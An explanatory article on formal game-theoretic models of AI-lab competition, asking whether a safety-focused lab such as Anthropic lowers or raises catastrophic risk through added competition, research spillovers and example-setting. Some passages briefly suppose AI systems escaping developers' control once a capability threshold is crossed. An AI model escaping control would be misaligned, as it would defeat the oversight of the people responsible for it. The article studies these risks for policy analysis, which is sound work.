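# Safety research spillovers from a cautious lab in formal models of AI competition

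## What is the race-to-the-top argument, and what does a race model contain?

A small number of companies, usually called labs, compete to build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because developers lose control of them. A few people who share that fear have started their own labs, on the theory that a careful lab at the frontier (among those building the most capable systems) will lead its rivals to become safer too. This claim is called the "race to the top". Its main proponent is Anthropic, which a group of OpenAI staff founded after leaving that company at the end of 2020. Critics answer that adding another strong lab makes all of them hurry. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of AI competition that bear on this dispute. Most of these models use numbers to illustrate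 scenarios, not to estimate the real risk.

### The case for joining and the case against

The race-to-the-top argument starts from the claim that safety research needs the largest models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods do not work on small models at all, and researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. Renting access to somebody else's model is not enough, because work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) requires building the systems in-house. So a safety lab has to work at or near the frontier, though Anthropic admits that its safety research could itself hasten the arrival of dangerous technology.

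In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), extends the argument from one lab's research to the whole industry. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei concludes that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist".

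He also concedes the main objection, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the concern that frontier companies intensify the race, bring powerful AI sooner and may end up deploying systems that destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic, still judges the company to be good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* concludes the opposite, that no safety progress at Anthropic or before it can justify the speed-up its researchers caused. Neither judgment is based on measurement. Carlsmith compares two imagined worlds and reports which one feels worse, while the other essay skips the details of the safety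 research on the ground that they carry little weight, and so largely assumes that the benefits are small.

In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a note on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak asks whether other labs will take notice of published safety work, and why they would. He also says the essay does not discuss the incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees will all face.

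### Three ways a cautious lab could help

The phrase "race to the top" covers several mechanisms that can succeed or fail separately. The simplest is that rivals reuse the lab's research. Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says a team under Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah worked on it for three or four years with no commercial application and shared its results publicly. Other companies then started their own interpretability work. Amodei says some found Anthropic's work inspiring and some worried about looking less responsible.

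Those reasons belong to different mechanisms. A rival that applies a published method to its own models doesn't have to invent the method itself, while a rival that opens an interpretability team to protect its reputation is imitating conduct, and would have done so even if Anthropic had kept every result secret. Counting new teams does not show which mechanism was at work.

The second channel is imitation of conduct. When recruits accept a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The standard example of imitation is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards to models that pass certain capability levels. In its notes on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success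 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta was slower, publishing its framework 17 months after Anthropic. The timing fits imitation, but companies had other reasons to write a framework, and a similar document is weaker evidence than similar behaviour. Even so, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous and severe critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

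The remaining channel does not require rivals to cooperate. One lab may build the decisive system, whose safety determines the outcome, so it matters whether that lab is careful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2026 policy as saying that if a single developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month. Amodei rejects the description, writing that the race to the top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than ...".

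The third channel helps only if the lab is ahead when it matters and behaves better than the runner-up would have. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, offers some evidence on behaviour by reporting Amodei's account of nine decisions that cost Anthropic commercially. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. This is his account of his own company, though the delay was public and costly. Each such decision also reduces the lead that this channel depends on.

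### The parts of a race model

A formal race model needs players, a choice for each player, a prize and a possible disaster. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast, and the prize for leading is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the prize. If only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one is fast and 30 percent if both are. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each lab 100, whichever lab caused it.

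| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | A gets 35, B gets 35 (disaster 10%) | A gets −4, B gets 44 (disaster 20%) |
| **Lab A fast** | A gets 44, B gets −4 (disaster 20%) | A gets 5, B gets 5 (disaster 30%) |

Each entry is a lab's average payoff across the possible outcomes. For instance, when both labs are careful, each expects to gain 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 from its chance at the prize and lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 from the risk of disaster, for a net payoff of 35.

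Lab A does better by going fast whether Lab B is careful (44 against 35) or fast (5 against −4). The same holds for B, so both go fast and each gets 5, although each would get 35 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its own choice alone. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled the race in these terms, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* calls it a classic collective-action problem, in which firms may all prefer a slower race but none can easily slow down alone. Staying out of the race doesn't protect a firm either, because a catastrophe also reaches firms that never joined.

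To represent a cautious lab in this table, suppose Lab A counts a disaster as a loss of 200 instead of 100. It now prefers to be careful whatever B does, by one point in each case. B still goes fast. The chance of disaster falls from 30 to 20 percent, and A's chance of winning the prize falls from 50 to 20 percent. But because the table has two labs from the start, it shows what happens when an existing lab becomes cautious, not when a cautious lab joins a race already under way.

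Published models are richer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, replace the choice between two speeds with a budget. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s. Its chance of winning, q, is its share of all the labs' performance, so a lab with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. (Other models use a more sensitive contest, in which a small lead goes further.) Safety is expressed as odds: s = 4 means four chances in five that this lab causes no disaster. With the prize set at 1, each lab then maximises

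u = σq − (1 − σ)d − cost of computing power

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens and d is what a disaster would cost the lab.

The effect of adding a lab depends on how σ combines the labs' separate safety efforts. In the main version, every lab can cause a disaster independently, so two labs that are each 80 percent safe have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of avoiding one, and a newcomer adds another source of disaster even if no other lab changes its behavior. In the alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the same two labs have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one, and a newcomer matters only by changing who wins and how carefully the labs behave. Jensen and colleagues keep the number of players fixed, so studying entry with this kind of model requires solving it twice, with and without the extra lab.

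Their formula for safety also includes a penalty that can make a given level of safety require more resources as performance rises. This is one way to represent the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money that a lab gives up to make a system safe. Amodei gave a commercial example in the reply that Constantin describes. Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

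When risk builds up over time, modellers usually work with a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over the period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.139 a year for ten years gives H = 1.39 and about a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Converting probabilities to hazards is useful because the hazards of independent dangers can be added. Two independent dangers that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe have a combined probability of 75 percent, not 100, while their hazards of 0.693 each add up to about 1.39. The same piece of safety research also lowers the probability of catastrophe by less when the world is already more dangerous. Cutting the total hazard H by 0.1 lowers the probability by about 8.6 percentage points when H starts at 0.2, but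 by only 2.6 points when it starts at 1.39.

### Counting the effects of entry

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei applies the term to knowledge of what happens inside AI models, and adds that Anthropic published all of its work on the subject. Such knowledge fits the definition once it is published, since a lab that keeps a method secret excludes everyone else. A safety spillover is the part of a lab's safety knowledge that others can use without paying for it. A capability spillover is the part of published research that makes rivals' systems more powerful or quicker to build.

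One paper can advance both safety and capabilities. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research aimed purely at capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is harder to classify because it makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. People in AI safety have long argued over whether it counted as safety research. Anthropic maintains that it did, because later safety methods grew out of it. A risk estimate counts the safety gain and the boost to capabilities separately, whatever the research is called.

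The change in cumulative hazard when a cautious lab enters then has four parts:

change in hazard = added competition + the newcomer's own conduct − safety spillovers + capability spillovers

Added competition is the extra hurry that one more lab causes, and its size varies considerably between models. The newcomer's conduct covers the danger from its own systems, the danger it averts if it wins in place of a more reckless lab, and the effect of its example on rivals, so this part can raise or lower risk. The parts also interact, because a rival that needs less effort to make its systems safe may use the freed effort to go faster, in which case the spillover reduces risk less than its technical merit suggests. Entry lowers risk when the combined effect of the parts on risk is negative.

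Judging whether Anthropic's entry did net harm requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Amodei told the Council that the years since the founders left OpenAI had been almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab, but that experiment compares Anthropic with OpenAI in a world that contains both. If Anthropic did not exist, some of its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI, strengthening an existing competitor, for better and worse, without adding a new one. Others might have gone to universities, non-profits or governments. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but cautions that one must also imagine what all of its staff would be doing instead. He lists the concentration of safety-minded people in one company among the reasons Anthropic might do net harm.

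Money and chips also have alternative uses. Carlsmith notes that some developers say they would go ahead whatever others did. If such a company would have taken Anthropic's place, with the same investors and computing power, then Anthropic added less competition than a count of labs implies.

Accounting for what a new lab's researchers would have done elsewhere can reverse the estimated effect of the lab's entry. Suppose the lab lowers cumulative hazard by 0.05 compared with a world in which its researchers do nothing, but the same people would have lowered it by 0.08 working elsewhere. The lab's entry then raises the hazard by 0.03. If the hazard starts at 1.39, this increase adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

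## How much risk does one more competitor add?

Of the four parts of that sum, race models bear most directly on added competition. They differ on how much risk it adds, and in some cases on whether it adds any. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about what resources a new lab brings and which labs can cause a disaster.

### A race decided by the gap between the top two

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. The other teams never finish,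 so their systems pose no risk.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping some precautions.

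Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is larger than e. For example, with e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop its safety level to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

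The average gap between the best two of n random capabilities is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. When μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 80 percent for four. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this formula as the starting point for its own model.

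These are averages over many possible races. In a particular race, a newcomer that ranks third changes nothing, because the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. A newcomer just behind the leader makes the race much more dangerous, while one far ahead of everybody makes it safer. For example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and e = 1, the risk is 90 percent. A third team with a capability of 0.9 would lead by 0.4 and lower the risk to 60 percent. The average risk still rises with the number of teams because close finishes become more common.

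What teams know about capabilities can reverse the result. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is 1 − μ/(en) until μ reaches en, above which every team is completely safe. More teams again make things worse, except where the race stays completely safe. But if each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, more teams can help. Only teams that know they are weak take large risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, a third team raises the risk from 56 to 63 percent. With μ = 5, when skill matters far more than corner-cutting, it lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.6 percent. (With full information at μ = 5, the third team raises it from about 10 to 14 percent.)

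AI companies that sell their models know a good deal about one another's capabilities, so they are closer to the full-information case, and the exception probably matters little for them. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes capability depend on how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, rather than on chance as in the previous model. The firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of getting there first, while resources put into safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival.

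Their main result on market structure is that fragmentation, or dividing the same industry among more firms, moves part of a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

Another competitor can reduce each firm's safety spending both by leaving it fewer resources and by pushing it to spend a smaller share of them on safety. Suppose a hypothetical industry has 120 units of resources. Two firms hold 60 each and spend half on safety, or 30 units per firm. If a third firm joins and the total stays the same, each firm has 40 units. If competition also pushes the safety share down to 40 percent, each firm spends only 16 units on safety. Whichever firm wins has then done about half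 as much safety work as before, although the industry's total safety spending has fallen by only a fifth.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, which is easiest to think of as a number of firms. A firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it only if the market is smaller than this. In larger markets, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that staying out gives a firm no protection from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

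Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The expected value of building AGI is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival builds it instead, the firm gets no prize but still bears the risk, for an expected value of −80. It is therefore rational for each firm to build AGI before a rival does, even though every firm would prefer that nobody built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap for two rival states that must decide how long to do safety research before deploying AGI, but because its model has only two players, it doesn't estimate how much risk a third would add.

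This result weakens the common inference that someone who founds a new lab expects the race to go well, because a pessimist would also join once enough others are racing.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on its safety reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers then have room for safety work alongside capability work. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

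### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has the most detailed numbers on adding a lab. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. With 50 percent in capability research, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because better models speed up research and computing power doubles every six months, so a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway on Gan's capability scale and 3 months for the rest. Because computing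 power keeps growing, halving the research share to 25 percent lengthens the period only to 22.1 months.

In the model, a system of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger system adds danger with each step up. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been. At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months. Gan takes the 75 percent, the 18 months and the number of companies (three) from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

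The central quantity is the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. Delay lowers hazard by giving safety knowledge time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also adds some by prolonging exposure to the dangerous systems that already exist. When labs race at full speed, the first effect is about 10.8 percent a month and the second about 2.6 percent. After rounding, V is 8.3 percent, meaning that another month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, that lowers it by about 2.2 percentage points.

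Against this saving, each lab weighs what it would lose by arriving later. Part of the loss is commercial. The labs compete for a prize, and each lab's chance of winning depends on its arrival date T:

chance of winning = exp(−κT) / (sum of exp(−κT) over all labs)

In this logit contest, the contest sensitivity κ sets how much a head start is worth. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Arriving first doesn't guarantee a win, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

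### The racing hurdle

Now take N labs that all move at the same speed, and let one of them consider arriving a month earlier. It has two gains and one cost, each measured as a proportion of what the lab expects to end up with:

- It gets its money sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. Gan sets this at 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of the prize improves, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own if they survive.
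- It makes catastrophe more likely. The lab runs only one of N frontier projects, so the extra hazard is V/N.

The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least that much. If one rule slowed every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning the prize would change and the industry would count the whole hazard, so the hurdle would be r. With three labs, the racing hurdle is 33 times r.

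An extra lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab carries a smaller fraction of the total hazard, so it ignores more of the harm it does, and each lab has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share, π, falls as labs are added, because each lab also has a business worth keeping even if it loses. Gan makes the prize worth three times one such business, so π is 60 percent with two labs, 50 percent with three and 43 percent with four, but the product (N − 1)π still rises.

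| Labs | Nr (% a month) | Contest part (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab adds about 0.63 to cumulative hazard and the fourth about 0.30. The fourth adds less because the labs reach their maximum speed. They reserve 5 percent for safety, so research cannot go above 95 percent. A fifth lab raises the hurdle again but doesn't speed up the labs any further.

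The three-lab row is an input, because Gan chose κ so that three labs would settle on 50 percent research, and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe follows from that share. Only the rows for two and four labs are results, and they depend heavily on κ, which nobody has measured. If κ is half as large, three labs put 8 percent into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent, so halving the contest's decisiveness lowers the risk slightly more than removing a lab does. If κ is twice as large, three labs already reach the 95 percent limit on research.

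The same thing happens if the takeoff period is shorter. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the full-speed period to 12 months, three labs go straight to maximum speed, so a fourth could not make them go any faster. The risk added by another competitor can therefore be large when labs are below maximum speed and close to zero when they have all reached it.

The risk from one more competitor also depends on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A month of delay is then worth only 1.7 percent to racing labs, and the difference in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A single extra lab can do less harm under this assumption because the race as a whole does less harm.

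### Does the newcomer bring its own danger?

The table rests on Gan's assumption that each of N labs carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so four labs are together exactly as dangerous as two at the same research share. This isolates how an extra lab changes every lab's incentives, but it makes the table awkward for judging a real entrant. In the model, the new lab's systems add no danger of their own, because every existing lab's systems become slightly less dangerous when it arrives. Gan says this is not an estimate of how another frontier project changes physical risk.

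As an alternative, Gan fixes the hazard per lab at a third of the three-lab total, however many labs there are. The hurdle becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

which works out at 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. Beyond three labs the pressure to race falls slightly. A lab no longer ignores more of its own hazard as the field grows, and in a crowded field a small head start adds less to its chance of the prize.

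Total risk still rises with every lab from the first to the fifth because more projects can go wrong. Solving Gan's equations with these hurdles gives a research share of about 34 percent for two labs and a 55 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs choose a share of about 43 percent, down from 50 percent with three labs, and the chance of catastrophe is about 83 percent.

These totals are close to the ones in the table, but the sources of risk are different. When the third lab joins, the two existing labs speed up and their combined hazard rises from about 0.81 to 0.92, while the newcomer's own systems add 0.46. When the fourth joins, the three existing labs slow a little and their hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.32, while the newcomer adds 0.44. Most or all of the increase now comes from the newcomer's own conduct rather than from added competition. This matters for a cautious lab because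 it can make its own systems safer than the average lab's but has no direct control over how its rivals respond.

By contrast, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a danger that depends only on the least restricted version of a technology, rather than a separate danger from each lab. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its version, and catastrophe strikes if the loosest one crosses an unknown threshold. Looser restrictions also make a player more likely to win. In the safest equilibrium, risk is highest with two competitors and falls with each one added, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe and the newcomer is no keener to win than the keenest existing player.

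Adding competitors lowers the chance of catastrophe here because the slight edge a player gains from recklessness is worth less against four rivals than against one, while catastrophe is equally bad for the player however many others die with it. In Polborn's formula, if winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe and the contest is very sensitive to each player's strength (an exponent of 30), the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players, 39 percent with three and 35 percent with four. With an exponent of 3, it falls from 6.7 to 6.1 and then 5.2 percent.

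Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which fragmentation makes things worse, so the same economist has found opposite effects under different assumptions. The 2025 result requires that two equally reckless labs be no more dangerous than one. That is reasonable if the threshold is a fact of nature, such as a capability level above which AI escapes control no matter who builds it. It is much less reasonable if disasters come from a particular lab's mistakes, stolen models or careless training, because each additional lab then adds another chance of disaster.

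### What a new lab takes from the others

The models also differ in where a newcomer's resources come from.

| Model | What stays the same when a lab joins | Effect of one more lab |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The range from which each team's capability comes | Raises average risk if capabilities are public; can lower it if they are private |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More speed, less safety, higher risk |
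| Gan, shared hazard | Computing power per lab, and total hazard at a given research share | Labs race harder until they reach the limit |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Computing power per lab, and hazard per lab at a given research share | Racing pressure peaks at three labs; total risk keeps rising up to five |
| Polborn | The threshold for catastrophe | Lowers risk beyond two players |

Adding a fourth lab to an industry of three increases total computing power by a third in Gan's model, but leaves it unchanged in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Which model is more realistic depends on where the new lab's money, staff and chips would otherwise have gone. If existing labs would have had them anyway, for instance because chip makers already sell all they can produce, the new lab mostly takes resources from its competitors. It increases the industry's total resources if it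 attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

A real entrant both divides existing resources and adds new ones, as Anthropic did when it took staff from OpenAI but raised its own money. The results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can be applied roughly to such a case in two steps. First, the new lab splits the existing pool, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Then its additional money restores what each firm had before. This brings AGI sooner still, but its effect on danger depends on how the number of firms compares with the critical market size. In a crowded industry, it raises the danger further. With only a few firms, it lowers the danger, so the net effect of the two steps could go either way.

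## Do rivals become more careful when the newcomer is cautious?

A newcomer can affect its rivals through its conduct even if it never publishes research. A lab that moves slowly is less of a threat, so the others may take more care, or they may try to pull further ahead. Race models produce both responses, depending mainly on how much rivals mind losing to the careful lab and how much they value a lead.

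### What rivals lose if a careful lab wins

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post that grew out of work with Nuño Sempere, models two developers who each divide fixed resources between capability and safety. A developer gets a if it deploys a safe AI first, a smaller amount b if its rival deploys a safe one first, and nothing if the winner's AI is unsafe. Let f be the developer's chance of deploying first, and let s₁ and s₂ be the chances that its own AI and its rival's would be safe. Its expected payoff is

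f × a × s₁ + (1 − f) × b × s₂

Moving some resources from safety to capability raises f and lowers s₁. The developer gains from this only if

(percentage fall in s₁) / (percentage rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂)/(a × s₁)

The right-hand side is the fraction of value the developer expects to lose if its rival wins. A more careful rival has a higher s₂, which reduces that loss and makes cutting corners on safety harder to justify.

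For example, suppose a developer values its rival's success 80 percent as much as its own. If both are equally safe, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the developer would give up at most 0.2 percent of its safety for a 1 percent better chance of winning. If the rival is 20 percent more likely to build a safe AI, the limit falls to 0.04 percent. Once that gap exceeds 25 percent, the developer would rather lose than win at its current safety level and should move resources into safety.

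The post suggests that a much safer rival always has this effect, but the effect also depends on how much the developer values that rival's success. If it values the rival's success only 40 percent as much as its own, a rival twice as safe still leaves the limit at 0.2. Caution is therefore more likely to reduce racing between labs that trust each other's aims. Where labs compete mainly for money, or each thinks the others would misuse powerful AI, one lab's good safety record does little to reassure the others.

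### One restrained lab among three

In Gan's model, a rival's victory has no value to the labs that lose, so the model isolates the effect of a lab's slowness on the contest. Because safety spending is fixed, a cautious lab is one that does less capability research. A lab that made its systems safer without slowing down would lower the total risk but leave its rivals' decisions unchanged, because the lower risk would make everything they might gain or keep more valuable by the same proportion.

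When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning the prize, p, goes up. This changes what a further head start is worth. The proportional gain from arriving a month earlier is

κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

where κ is the contest sensitivity, Π is the prize and B is the value of the business that a lab keeps whether or not it wins. The gain is small for a lab with hardly any chance of winning and for one that is almost certain to win. With a prize three times as large as B, it peaks at a chance of one in three. Three equal labs are already at this peak, so slight restraint by one of them leaves the others' speed unchanged. Greater restraint pushes the others past the peak, and they slow down.

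More generally, when N labs start out nearly equal, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

If the ratio is lower, they speed up. With two labs, any prize satisfies the condition. The prize must be worth more than three times B with three labs, more than eight times B with four, and more than fifteen times B with five. At the prize Gan assumes, a fourth lab that held back slightly could therefore make its rivals go faster, unless they were already at maximum speed.

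Gan then fixes one lab's research share and lets the other two respond. The common rule in the table holds all three labs to the same share. The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize follows from Gan's formulas for arrival dates.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
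|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% | |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The bottom row uses the share that all three labs would choose if they maximised their joint payoff. Most of the improvement there comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen from 75 to 61 percent, so their response contributes only the last 4 points. When the restrained lab stops at 10 percent, its rivals' response contributes about 1 point.

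With a fixed hazard per lab, the chance of catastrophe in a race between two labs is 55 percent. A third lab raises it to 75 percent if it races like the others, to 68 percent if it stops at 10 percent research, and to 57 percent if it does almost no research. Caution makes the newcomer's arrival much less harmful, but the risk still rises in all three cases. The most cautious newcomer adds little risk mainly because it barely takes part. To reduce the risk, a new lab would have to do something that this model leaves out, such as sharing its safety research.

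### Commitments and public projects

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. According to UChicago News, their model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, possibly leaving every firm better off. The paper's abstract says only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments". In Gan's results, strong restraint also slows rivals when there are three labs, but the response may be weak.

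The commitment has to be convincing because a cautious lab is as tempted to speed up as its rivals are. Even if all three labs in Gan's model promised to keep to the 0.06 percent share, each could gain by speeding up again, since another month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than the racing hurdle requires. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

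Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them all to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it could lower risk through safety work without making any lab less eager to race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government can also raise welfare in some environments by entering the race itself and proceeding cautiously. UChicago News describes a government-sponsored project that, by putting safety ahead of speed, would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

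A government can keep funding a cautious project that has little chance of winning the commercial prize, whereas a private lab needs customers and investors to pay for its chips. In Gan's model, a private lab that cuts its research share to 10 percent lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 19 percent. Investors may not accept a much larger drop, and rivals know this, so they have reason to doubt that a private lab will stay slow. Public ownership doesn't guarantee restraint either, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI would be adding another competitor to the race.

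### When money for the cautious lab backfires

A cautious lab that impresses investors can buy more computing power, which has much the same effect as a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one of which gets its computing power at half price. If the developers differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one often leads to a lower risk of disaster than subsidising the more worried one.

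The less worried developer is quicker to sacrifice safety under pressure. If its cautious rival gets subsidized computing power, the less worried developer cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for this with extra safety work. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead and can put more into safety, while its cautious rival sacrifices relatively little safety to catch up.

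The result can reverse when higher performance makes safety much more expensive. It may then be better to subsidise the more worried developer, for instance if safety work is very productive or computing power is already expensive.

The answer also depends on why a developer is cautious. Jensen and colleagues consider developers who agree on how bad a disaster would be but disagree about how hard it is to prevent one. If the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is always better to subsidise the developer who thinks safety is hard, because a developer who thinks safety takes almost no effort has little reason to spend the subsidy on it. If the disagreement is smaller, helping the more cautious developer can be the worse choice. The rule also fails if losing developers can cause a disaster too.

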